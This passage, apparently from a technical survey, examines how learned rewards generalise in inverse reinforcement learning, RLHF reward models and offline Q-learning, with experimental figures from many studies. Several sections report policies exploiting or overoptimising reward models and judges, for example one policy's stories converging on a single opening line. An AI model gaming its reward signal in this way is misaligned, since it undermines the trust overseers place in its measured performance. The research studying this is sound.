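Tucker and colleagues tested directly for memorisation. They applied AIRL to two video games, using eight trajectories from a policy they had trained on the true score. The games were Catcher, in which the player moves a paddle to catch falling blocks, and Enduro, an Atari racing game with steering, collisions and changing scenery. A state in an Atari game consists of 28,224 pixel values, which gives a discriminator plenty of incidental detail for recognising eight trajectories.

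In the standard version, each round of discriminator training used the learner's latest 1,024 steps and an equal number of steps from the demonstrations. Tucker and colleagues suspected that this was too little data, so they added steps from the learner's earlier rounds. They also tried giving the discriminator a low-dimensional version of each image, produced by an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it) trained on frames from random play. The policy still received the full image.

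They then tested the discriminator on new trajectories from the same expert policy. Once the learner plays like the expert, a discriminator that has not overfitted should reject half of these, because it has no difference to detect. If it rejects more than half, it has learned to recognise the eight recordings instead of the expert's way of playing. This test can miss overfitting when the learner is poor, because a poor learner is easy to tell from the expert, and even a discriminator that has memorised a good deal might then accept most of the unseen trajectories. Comparing the rejection rates for unseen and recorded expert trajectories would avoid this problem.

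The larger training sets greatly reduced the rejection rate in both games, even though there were still eight demonstrations. In Catcher, the compressed input helped only when the training set was small. In Enduro, it helped so much that a discriminator with compressed input and 1,024 frames rejected fewer unseen trajectories than one with raw images and more than 16,000 frames.

The policies did not improve in step with the test results. Training-set size affected the learner's score more than compression did, although compression had the larger effect on the test in Enduro. With large training sets, the learner came close to the expert in Catcher, and compression made no difference. In Enduro, the standard version scored zero, the same as random play. With larger training sets, the learner earned some points with or without compression, but far fewer than the expert's 400 or more. Tucker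 and colleagues caution that larger training sets may have benefits that their test does not capture. For example, the reward may change less abruptly between rounds when the discriminator also trains on the learner's older behaviour.

Like a test on withheld northern routes, this test cannot show whether the reward is useful in a part of the game that the expert never enters.

### Training from new starting points

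Szot and colleagues studied that situation in a simple task where a point on a plane has five steps to reach a goal at the centre. There are four demonstrations, one from each corner. The researchers trained a reward network with each of several methods, froze it, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. Some of these policies started where the demonstrations did, and others started in places that did not overlap with the demonstrations' starting points.

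The AIRL reward formed an X, high along the four demonstrated paths and uniformly low between them. Szot and colleagues' method, BC-IRL, produced a reward that increased towards the goal from every direction. The results below are squared distances from the goal at the end of an episode, with standard errors over three training runs.

| Method | Demonstrated starts | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
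| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| GCL | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

The method that most clearly failed to generalise was f-IRL, which trains the reward so that the learner visits states as often as the expert does. AIRL's average also rose sharply, but its standard error was larger than the average, so the runs must have differed widely. The exact method, which computes Z by dividing the plane into cells, gave mediocre and very uneven results from both sets of starts, so estimating Z from samples is probably not the only problem.

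BC-IRL differs from the others in how it judges a reward. It has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the learner explores and changes its policy weights from θ to θ′ so as to collect more of the current reward. In the outer loop, the algorithm compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's actions in the demonstrated states:

$$L(\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{expert}}\Big[\big(\pi_{\theta'(\psi)}(s)-a\big)^2\Big]$$

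Because θ′ depends on the reward weights ψ, the algorithm can differentiate through the policy update and find the change in reward that would have brought the policy closer to the expert. To reduce this loss, the reward must vary in a way that moves the policy toward the expert, including across the states the learner passes through while exploring. A high reward on the recorded states is not enough by itself. The explored states therefore help to train the reward even if the expert never visited them.

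All the methods used a reward network with a single hidden layer of 128 units and only the state as input, so network size cannot explain the difference between the X and the bowl. AIRL's reward still took the shape of an X, which shows that the popular remedy of making rewards depend only on the state has limits. Szot and colleagues cite earlier evidence from Fu and colleagues that state-only rewards generalise better, but Tucker and colleagues found little difference between state-only and state-action rewards in Catcher.

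The AIRL reward still put the goal in roughly the right place, because all four demonstrations end there and the arms of the X therefore cross close to the true centre. The policies in the table were trained for 5 million steps. When Szot and colleagues trained the AIRL policy for 15 million, its distance to the goal fell to 0.08 for the new starts, the same as for the demonstrated ones. Much of the failure therefore came from a weak learning signal rather than a wrong optimum. The learner had to wander until it found one of the arms, which is feasible on a small plane but could take far too long in a larger space.

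BC-IRL's advantage was smaller when an obstacle blocked the way to the goal. From new starts it ended at 0.79 ± 0.65, about the same as exact maximum-entropy IRL at 0.83 ± 0.01, while AIRL ended at 1.42. These figures support a lead only over the approximate methods, although Szot and colleagues say the findings are the same as without the obstacle. A hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal also did better than BC-IRL's learned reward.

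The stronger evidence comes from a simulated Fetch robot arm that has to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a target. Szot and colleagues provided 100 demonstrations, with targets in a cube 20 centimetres on each side, and then trained new policies for targets in larger cubes. With a 40-centimetre cube, policies trained on the AIRL reward succeeded 94% of the time and those trained on the BC-IRL reward always succeeded. The success rates fell to 34% and 76% in the hardest setting, a 55-centimetre cube, where the original cube fills only about 5% of the volume. In the same setting, the policy that AIRL had learned alongside its reward succeeded 38% of the time without retraining, and a policy that copied the expert's actions succeeded 35% of the time. The AIRL reward therefore had no advantage over either policy at 55 centimetres, although it had been much more useful than both at 40.

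More demonstrations of the same kind did not help AIRL. In the hardest setting, it succeeded 42% of the time with 5 demonstrations and 38% with 100. This suggests that the problem was poor coverage rather than sampling noise, since all the demonstrations had targets in the same small cube.

Results on a three-fingered robot hand, where each method had a single demonstration, are less favourable to BC-IRL. When the starting positions varied, BC-IRL's squared error grew from 0.002 to about 0.006, and AIRL's grew from 0.007 to about 0.012. BC-IRL was more accurate throughout, but both got worse by a similar amount. BC-IRL is also sensitive to its settings. When the policy's learning rate was too high, success on the Fetch training task fell from nearly 100% to between 2% and 64%.

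### Regularising the discriminator

A less drastic remedy keeps the adversarial method but restricts the discriminator. Several regularisers make its output change gradually. A *gradient penalty* discourages steep slopes, and *spectral normalisation* limits how much each layer can stretch its input. A smooth discriminator cannot drop from 0.99 to 0.01 very close to a recorded state, so the reward can still guide a learner that is farther away. *Mixup* trains the discriminator on blends of expert and learner examples, with labels blended to match. Peng and colleagues' *variational discriminator bottleneck* limits how much information about the input the discriminator can use. Tucker and colleagues suggest the bottleneck for the overfitting that remained in their video-game experiments, because it had stabilised adversarial IRL in simple point-mass tasks, but they did not try it.

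Orsini and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training more than 500,000 agents with randomly varied settings. They used eleven demonstrations per task and kept only every twentieth step. Spectral normalisation worked best overall. Close behind were the gradient penalty and two ordinary methods from supervised learning, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On the four easiest walking and running tasks, the learner did very well without a regulariser. Regularisation mattered more for a humanoid robot and for tasks with a five-fingered hand.

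Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Orsini and colleagues suspect that such slow training itself acts as a regulariser. Comparisons at a single learning rate can therefore exaggerate the benefit of adding a penalty.

Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators with a single hidden layer did best on every task. With demonstrations from trained policies, the layer's width made little difference unless it was very small. With human demonstrations, narrower discriminators did significantly better, as did those with stronger regularisation or lower learning rates. Orsini and colleagues infer that it is easier to overfit to the quirks of human behaviour than to those of a trained policy. Their study comes closer to testing Li and Burdick's warning than Li and Burdick's own simulations did, because it varies both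 the size of the network and the source of the behaviour.

The human data covered only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and also differed in other ways. People could stop when they thought they had finished, but the learner always had to continue for 200 steps. Some of the hammering demonstrations had probably failed. No learner could match such recordings exactly, so a large discriminator could always detect a difference in timing, whether or not it had memorised any quirks. This may also explain why, with human data, the discriminator worked better when it used only states and not actions.

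Orsini and colleagues measured how well the learner performed the demonstrated task, so their rankings do not show which regulariser produces the best reward for a new task.

### Demonstrators with different habits

Smoothness does not stop a network from rewarding a habit like the driver's preference for the old ring road, because a smooth network can easily represent that preference. Adding routes from other drivers might help if those drivers have different habits. But if most of the recordings are hers, a discriminator trained on the pooled data will still score ring-road routes as more expert-like.

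Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, keep the demonstrators' data separate and penalise features that are informative for some demonstrators but not for others. Let L_e be the discriminator's loss on the data of demonstrator e, and multiply the network's output f by a number w that equals 1. The penalty is

$$\lambda\sum_e\left(\frac{\partial L_e(w f)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

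where λ sets its strength. The derivative is zero when neither a larger nor a smaller output would fit that demonstrator better. A discriminator that relies on the ring road would do better with a larger output for the first driver and a smaller one for the rest, so it incurs a penalty. If all the drivers get steadily closer to their destination, a discriminator that relies on this progress can suit everyone at once.

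In one small grid world, five groups of demonstrators travelled from left to right by different paths. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL gave high reward along the recorded paths. A smoothness penalty only simplified this reward, whereas the invariance penalty made it increase towards the right.

Ovinnikov and colleagues also ran experiments on simulated robots. They learned a reward with AIRL, randomly changed the masses of the robots' body parts, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The table gives the average true return of these policies, with the expert's returns for comparison.

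| Robot | Expert | AIRL alone | With smoothness penalty | With invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The smoothness penalty alone accounted for most of the improvement on three of the five robots, but it seriously hurt performance on the humanoid. The invariance penalty was the only option that worked reasonably well on all five. Rewards taken from GAIL's discriminator usually trained much worse policies, with or without penalties. This is expected, because the discriminator's output becomes uninformative when imitation succeeds.

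These figures probably overstate the benefit of the penalties, because Ovinnikov and colleagues selected the penalty strengths separately for each robot. Choosing the best-performing value this way requires knowing the true reward. The demonstrators were also less diverse than the theory assumes. For each robot, they were pretrained policies with random noise added to about 30% of their actions, quite unlike several people with settled preferences. The method can also remove only the habits on which demonstrators differ. If none of the drivers has heard of the bypass, avoiding it looks as invariant as heading for the destination.

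The evidence that the invariance penalty also improves imitation is mixed. In an earlier paper, *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) reported that it raised GAIL's returns from 2,163 to 4,291 on the ant and from 942 to 2,353 on HalfCheetah. A gradient penalty based on mixup raised them to 3,292 and 1,983, but slightly lowered the returns on the other two robots. In a simple navigation task, though, one of GAIL's best results came without the invariance penalty. The 2024 paper found no significant effect while the learner was training alongside the discriminator, and reported a benefit only when a new policy learned from the finished reward.

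### When a memorised reward is enough

Many people who use these methods want a policy that imitates the expert in the same setting, and they discard the reward after training. For them, it may not matter that the reward is high only near the demonstrations. Policies trained with Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder simulated robots, and on the humanoid they matched the expert with every amount of data tested. According to figures that Baram and colleagues reproduce, GAIL achieved a return of 3,614 with four demonstrations of a hopping robot, while a policy trained to copy the expert's actions achieved 51.

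Imitation can succeed with a reward that is high only near the demonstrations because the discriminator keeps training. It only has to distinguish the learner's current behaviour from the expert's well enough to guide the learner's next improvement, and it then trains on the learner's new behaviour. A low reward away from the demonstrations can even help if unfamiliar states are dangerous, since it discourages the learner from entering them.

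Even in the demonstrated setting, the learner needs some signal to reach the expert's states. The standard version of AIRL never reached them in Enduro. A finished reward can also fail to train a new policy even if the learner trained alongside it succeeded. In the point-mass task, GCL's learner ended almost exactly at the goal while its reward was still changing. A new policy trained on the frozen reward, from the same starting points, ended at a squared distance of 2.07 from the goal, the worst result of any method.

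## Reward models trained on comparisons, and the effect of their size

A discriminator can succeed by recognising which trajectories came from the expert. A reward model trained on comparisons is less able to use this shortcut, because both trajectories in a pair can come from the same source. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers to the same prompt, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is usually frozen during the second step, so it must score answers that may be quite unlike its training data.

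### From a judgment to a loss

Let R(A) and R(B) be the total scores of two trajectories, where each total is the sum of the network's scores for the individual steps. For a written answer, the network usually gives a single score to the whole text. The Bradley-Terry model applies the Boltzmann choice model to these two totals, with b = 1:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{\exp\big(R(A)\big)}{\exp\big(R(A)\big)+\exp\big(R(B)\big)}=\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

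Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(R(A)) gives the second form. If A scores 1 point more than B, the model predicts that a judge will prefer A 73% of the time. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual outcome. If m is the margin by which the winner's score exceeds the loser's, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(m)=\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big)$$

The slope of this loss is −σ(−m), so each update pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the probability the model gives to the opposite outcome. This probability shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

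Only differences between scores matter, as with Q-values in the Boltzmann model. A comparison of trajectories also doesn't show which step led to the preference. If a passenger prefers one route to another, the network can attribute the whole difference to a single intersection, and only comparisons between other, overlapping routes can correct this.

### Pairs with a single judgment

When an agent made ten choices in each state, its choices were unanimous in only about a tenth of the states, pushing the fitted difference there towards infinity. Preference datasets often contain just one judgment per pair, which is always unanimous. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, the true margin is 1, but a single recorded judgment for A can push the fitted margin towards infinity.

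| Fitted margin | Loss on the recorded judgment | Expected loss on a new judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.69 |

The reward model ranks A above B at all three margins, so its accuracy on new judgments of this pair stays at 73% while its loss more than quadruples. Someone who tracks only accuracy can therefore miss this kind of overfitting.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how a single comparison can lead a policy to choose the wrong answer. In their example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, a fully fitted model scores it infinitely far above the first, and a policy trained on these scores chooses the third answer despite its true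 reward of 0.

A larger dataset does not necessarily solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is an example with three answers in which the fitted model's excess loss on new comparisons can be arbitrarily large with a probability of at least 0.09. One pair of answers in this example is rare and is compared only once on average. It is compared exactly once about 37% of the time, and the judgment favors the worse answer in 27% of those cases, which gives a probability of about 0.10. The estimates converge to the true rewards if the set of answers and the frequency of each comparison stay fixed as the data grow. In RLHF, however, new prompts keep bringing new answers that few people have judged.

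Repeated passes over the data make the overfitting worse. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 observation by Ouyang and colleagues that a reward model's test loss can start to rise after a single pass. Zhu and colleagues explain why stopping after one pass works. If all answers start with equal scores, one gradient step over the whole dataset gives each answer a score proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-answer example, the first answer gets about 462 units, the second about −462, and the third either 1 or −1, so a lucky win can no longer put the third answer on top. The scores are still inaccurate because the second and third answers are equally bad but get very different scores.

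### Softening the labels

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, iterative data smoothing, updates the labels as well as the network. A label y starts at 1 if answer A won and at 0 if it lost. After each pass, the label moves part of the way towards the model's current prediction:

$$y_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,y_t+\beta\,\sigma\big(R_{t+1}(A)-R_{t+1}(B)\big)$$

Suppose β is 0.7 and the model gives the winner a probability of 0.6 after the first pass. The label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The loss for this pair is now lowest at a margin of 0.94, so further training does not widen the margin without limit.

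The method treats common and rare pairs differently because their scores change at different speeds. A common pair receives many updates, so its scores match the recorded win rate before its labels have moved far. A rare pair's scores change slowly, so its labels have time to drift towards ½, after which the pair has little influence.

Even with smoothing, training must stop at the right time. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the process stops changing only when the margin is zero and the label is ½, so unlimited training would erase even well-supported preferences. Their guarantee covers a period in which the scores have settled but the labels have hardly changed. In their experiments with neural networks, they set β to 0.7, which moves the labels far in a single pass, so the guarantee does not explain why the method worked there.

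For those experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a public dataset of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. They treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the true rewards and drew new random labels from them using the Bradley-Terry model. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, but with smoothing, the test loss kept falling until it levelled off. Larger models improved more after the first pass, possibly because they supplied more accurate labels.

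This test was favourable to smoothing because all the noise in the labels was random. Smoothing cannot correct a consistent mistake, such as most judges preferring a confident answer to a correct one. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias, as well as random variation, may contribute to overfitting.

The noise in human labels also depends on the question annotators are asked. Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, trained reward models for generated video and had five annotators label the same material in two ways. The annotators agreed 55% of the time when comparing pairs of videos and 77% of the time when judging whether single videos passed a stated criterion. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, rose from 0.35 to 0.49. Lian and colleagues then paired passing videos with failing ones to get training data for the Bradley-Terry loss without asking anyone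 to compare two videos.

### Overoptimisation

Even a reward model that predicts new judgments well can lead to *overoptimisation*, in which a policy optimised for high scores produces outputs that the model overrates. Research on this problem usually starts from a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. According to Zhu and colleagues, the study found that the true reward rises while the policy is still close to its initial version but falls as training continues.

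Zhu and colleagues' experiment shows that early stopping may not prevent this. They trained policies on the version of each reward model with the lowest validation loss, before overfitting began. The true reward still began to fall after a few thousand steps of policy training with the ordinary reward model, but it continued to grow with the smoothed one.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the initial policy π₀. The best policy under this penalty gives an answer y the probability

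$$\pi_\lambda(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\exp\big(\lambda R(y)\big)$$

where a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Suppose 10% of the initial policy's answers are good, with a true reward of 2, and nearly all the rest are ordinary, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. One answer in 10,000 has a defect that makes it worthless, but the reward model gives it a score of 10.

| λ | Share of defective answers | Average score | Average true reward |
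|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 57% | 6.12 | 0.38 |
| 1.5 | 99% | 9.92 | 0.01 |

If the held-out comparisons come from the initial policy, only about one pair in 5,000 contains a defective answer, so the error lowers accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. The error can occur without overfitting, because the training data may contain no defective answers. It becomes important when the policy produces such answers far more often.

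In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) measured how poorly accuracy on a fixed test set can predict the quality of the trained policy. Their policies were language models that write short stories. They first trained a 32B model on pairs of human-written stories that Reddit users had voted on, and treated its choices as the ground truth. They then trained smaller models to imitate these choices. Each of these judges read two stories and named the better one, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. The judges' choices were used to train the policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred story more probable relative to a rejected one. The current policy generated new stories throughout, so the judges had to assess writing that changed during training.

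At every size, judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the 32B model on human-written stories more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet the judges that answered immediately trained the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their policies' best ratings were higher by an average of 126 Elo points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67% on the usual Elo scale. In one experiment, a policy trained with a 4B reasoning judge reached 803 points but fell to 501 by the end, while a policy trained with a judge that had received no training on the task ended at 542. Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training the judge, since a 4B judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

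These experiments do not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge also had different training objectives. The 32B model also answers immediately, so it may share some preferences with the judges that do the same. In one run, 94% of the stories from a policy's highest-rated stage began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, 235B model to compare the best outputs, it chose those from policies trained with the immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases. The policies may therefore have exploited the 32B model as well as the smaller judges.

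Letting the policy move further from its starting point sometimes improved its ratings. Raychev and colleagues weakened DPO's penalty on this movement in steps, and the policy's best rating from the 32B model rose from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest. Training may have ended before the ratings began to fall.

Held-out accuracy also says little about how a reward model scores outputs that are all good. The standard Bradley-Terry loss places no limit on score differences between two passing videos, so a model may give some of them very high scores because of an irrelevant feature. Lian and colleagues added pairs of passing videos labelled as ties, with the loss

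$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is smallest when the two scores are equal. Accuracy barely changed, from 77.6% to 78.3%. But a video generator trained on the new reward scored 0.900 instead of 0.869 on a benchmark of how realistic people look, and its score for motion quality rose from 0.17 to 0.33. Adding a penalty that trained the reward model to classify each video as good or bad had the opposite effect. Accuracy was almost unchanged at 78.3%, but the generator's two scores dropped to 0.883 and 0.115. This penalty reduced the average margin between passing and failing videos from 3.72 to 2.97, and Lian and colleagues suspect that it removed the finer distinctions the generator needed.

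### How size affects the reward and the policy

Researchers usually build large reward models from pretrained language or vision-language models, so a larger reward model starts with more knowledge as well as more capacity. This makes them different from the discriminators in Orsini and colleagues' study, where narrower networks did better with human demonstrations.

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of larger reward models. The researchers trained reward models with 1B to 26B parameters to judge whether one image was better than another, and used the probability of the word "yes" as the reward. They then trained image generators on each reward and had people check how well the images matched their prompts. The table gives the results for Seedream 3.0, which scored 74.1 before this training. The in-domain test pairs came from the same source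 as the training data, and the out-of-domain pairs came from public datasets.

| Reward model | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Human rating of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 64.7% | 69.1% | 74.9 |
| 2B | 69.4% | 69.6% | 75.3 |
| 4B | 65.4% | 71.9% | 79.5 |
| 8B | 74.9% | 71.9% | 81.6 |
| 26B | 78.4% | 80.9% | 84.8 |

The ratings rose at every step, even when one of the accuracy measures fell or stayed the same. The gains were smaller with another generator, FLUX.1-dev, whose rating rose from 67.0 to 70.7 with the 1B reward model and to 73.6 with the 26B one.

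Wu and colleagues also claim that larger reward models are harder to exploit. Their evidence is that rewards still varied widely late in training with the 26B model, but hardly varied with the smallest ones. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed to producing uniform, high-scoring images. However, they measured the variance using each reward model's own scores, and a larger model might give the same images a wider range of scores. Tracking human ratings throughout training would be a more direct test, because if the generator were exploiting the reward model, the ratings would fall while the reward kept rising.

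Lian and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes with three passes over 500,000 pairs, then tested them on videos from generators absent from the training data. They found that increasing model size brought much smaller gains above 8B parameters.

| Quality judged | Size | Accuracy on familiar generators | Accuracy on new generators | Margin on new generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical realism and body shape | 1B | 76.3% | 77.7% | 2.95 |
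| | 8B | 78.5% | 81.4% | 5.51 |
| | 14B | 78.6% | 81.7% | 5.19 |
| Match with the prompt | 1B | 77.5% | 58.5% | 0.33 |
| | 8B | 79.0% | 63.5% | 0.92 |
| | 14B | 78.8% | 65.3% | 0.71 |

The margin on new generators fell from 5.51 at 8B parameters to 5.19 at 14B, and Lian and colleagues suggest that the largest model may be overfitting. This is weak evidence, since accuracy on the same videos rose slightly and a smaller margin can also mean that a model is less overconfident about unfamiliar material. The drop is also not much larger than the variation they found when they connected the output to different layers of the 14B model, which gave margins between 5.17 and 5.39. The results do support their other explanation, that the extra parameters could add little with this amount of data.

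Lian and colleagues also did not train a separate video generator with each size of reward model. Wu and colleagues found that increasing the reward model's size from 4B to 8B left out-of-domain accuracy unchanged but raised the human rating by 2.1 points. A 14B video reward model might likewise train a better generator than one would expect from its accuracy. Wu and colleagues also found their largest gain in out-of-domain accuracy between 8B and 26B, a range that Lian and colleagues only partly covered.

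The source of the labels may matter too. Raychev and colleagues trained their judges on the verdicts of one fixed model, so larger judges could imitate more of its preferences without also fitting disagreements between people. With immediate-answer judges, a 4B-parameter policy's best rating rose from 1,488 with a 4B judge to 1,549 with an 8B judge and 1,719 with a 14B judge, so extra capacity helped even when the judge was larger than the policy. With reasoning judges, the best rating was slightly higher with the 8B judge (1,507) than with the 14B judge (1,451).

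The size of the policy also matters. With a 4B reasoning judge, policies of 0.6B and 1.7B were still near their best ratings after about 460 steps, while the 4B policy's rating peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy's around step 130, and both then declined. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, although Raychev and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Wu and colleagues found that larger generators benefit more from a larger reward model. Moving from an 8B to a 26B reward model raised Seedream 3.0's rating by 3.2 points, but that of a version about one-fifth the size by only 1.8.

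Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models can adapt to different preferences. For each of 1,097 tasks, they generated four answers in different styles and wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For example, one prompt might ask for a precise legal definition of armed robbery and another for an explanation aimed at teenagers. A reward model then had to pick the answer that suited the prompt. The best of the 24 models and scoring methods they tested picked correctly 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

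Zhou and Li conclude that size brings limited gains on this task. A 235B language model that ranked all four answers at once chose correctly between two answers 69.8% of the time, only 3 points more often than a 7B model that used a different scoring method. An 8B model trained specifically to output reward scores chose correctly 70.0% of the time. But a 7B model using the same ranking method as the 235B model scored only 58.2%, so scale may have helped considerably when the method stayed the same, though these two models also belong to different generations. The 235B model had no special training as a reward model. These results provide little evidence about whether extra capacity causes overfitting to comparisons, but they show that a larger model can still be unreliable. When Zhou and Li rephrased a prompt without changing its meaning, the 235B model gave the same ranking for all three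 versions only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the 8B reward model.

### Two reward models from one language model

Reward models of nearly the same size, trained on the same data with the same loss, can still generalise differently. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two ways of getting a score from a language model. An *explicit* reward model multiplies the language model's internal representation of a prompt x and answer y, a vector h(x, y), by a trained vector u. An *implicit* reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the answer, relative to its probability before training:

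$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y),\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

DPO trains the implicit kind, and here β is a fixed scaling factor.

To see why they differ, suppose the internal representations stay fixed and every answer is a single token (a word or part of a word). In one training pair, "yes" is preferred to "no". Training the explicit model on this pair moves u towards the representation of "yes" and away from that of "no". If "certainly" has a representation similar to "yes", its score rises too. The implicit model has separate output weights for each token, and this pair changes only the weights for "yes" and "no". Its scores for "certainly" and "never" therefore stay equal, however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that in this setting the implicit model's accuracy on unseen tokens remains at 50%,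 while the explicit model can generalise if the representations are well organised.

The implicit models did even worse than this in experiments where all the weights could change. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed, using four fixed phrasings of each. Both kinds were perfectly accurate on these phrasings. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models were still perfectly accurate, but the implicit ones chose correctly only about 2% of the time. According to the researchers' analysis, this can happen because making one phrasing more probable can lower the scores of other phrasings with the same meaning.

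One alternative explanation is that implicit models have a harder task because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a route is much easier than finding one. The implicit model recognised correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, even though it could not produce any correct routes.

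With six language models of 1B to 8B parameters trained on general chat data, explicit reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones on paraphrased and translated answers, but implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and programming, which differed from the training data in subject. In Zhou and Li's benchmark, an explicit 8B model chose correctly between two answers 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.4% for an implicit model from the same family.

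Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the effects of design and size. When they replaced the comparative "yes" score of their 8B reward model with a conventional numerical output, FLUX.1-dev's rating fell from 73.0 to 70.8, about the same as with the 1B reward model that used the "yes" score. For Seedream 3.0, the same change lowered the rating only from 81.6 to 80.7, whereas reducing the reward model from 8B to 1B lowered it to 74.9.

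## Value networks trained on recorded experience

When the recorded data already include rewards, the network only has to estimate long-term value. Its errors can still do more damage than a reward model's, because overestimated values steer the policy toward the wrong actions and also enter the network's own training targets.

### Targets that the network produces itself

Temporal-difference (TD) learning reduces the squared TD error of each recorded step:

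$$\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)^2$$

Here Q̄ is an older copy of the network. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards the target while the copy stays fixed. The copy is then updated towards the network, which changes the targets. Repeating this carries information about a reward backwards through the log, first to the last step before the reward and then to the step before that. Many algorithms choose a′ with a second network, the policy, instead of taking the maximum over actions, and the Q-network is then called the *critic*. The policy is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, so the effect is similar.

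The maximum runs over every action available in s′, so a target can depend on the estimated value of an action that nobody took. Suppose drivers earn a reward of 1 for reaching a depot and nothing for any other step, and γ is 0.9. Every recorded route goes from A to B to C and then turns right to the depot. The correct Q-values of these steps are 1 at C, 0.9 at B and 0.81 at A. A left turn at C leads to a dead end and is worth 0, but no driver took it. If the network outputs 5 for the left turn, the target at B becomes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the target at A becomes 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05. On a longer route, the value ten steps before C would be 1.74 instead of 0.35.

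After training, the TD error is zero on every recorded step, and also on withheld routes along the same roads. But a policy that follows the network's Q-values will turn left at C. If the agent could drive, it would soon reach the dead end, record a reward of 0 and correct the error, but it can't do this when it learns only from a fixed log. This failure is usually called *extrapolation error*.

Shared weights can make it worse. Suppose that raising the Q-value at B also raises the value of the left turn at C, which stays 1.2 times as high. The target at B is then 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times B's current value, so B's value grows by 8% each time the copy is updated. After 50 such updates, it is 47 times its starting value.

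### Conservative Q-learning

*Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from a fixed log, without any further interaction. One of its standard algorithms, conservative Q-learning (CQL), adds a penalty that lowers the values of unrecorded actions. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, use a version with this loss, averaged over the recorded steps:

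$$\alpha\Big[\log\sum_{\hat a}\exp Q(s,\hat a)-Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\Big(r+\gamma\,\bar Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)^2$$

The policy chooses a′, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term in square brackets is the negative log-likelihood of the recorded action under the Boltzmann choice model with b = 1, which Li and Burdick's method also minimises. CQL therefore combines TD learning with imitation of the recorded actions, and when α is very large, it does little except imitate them.

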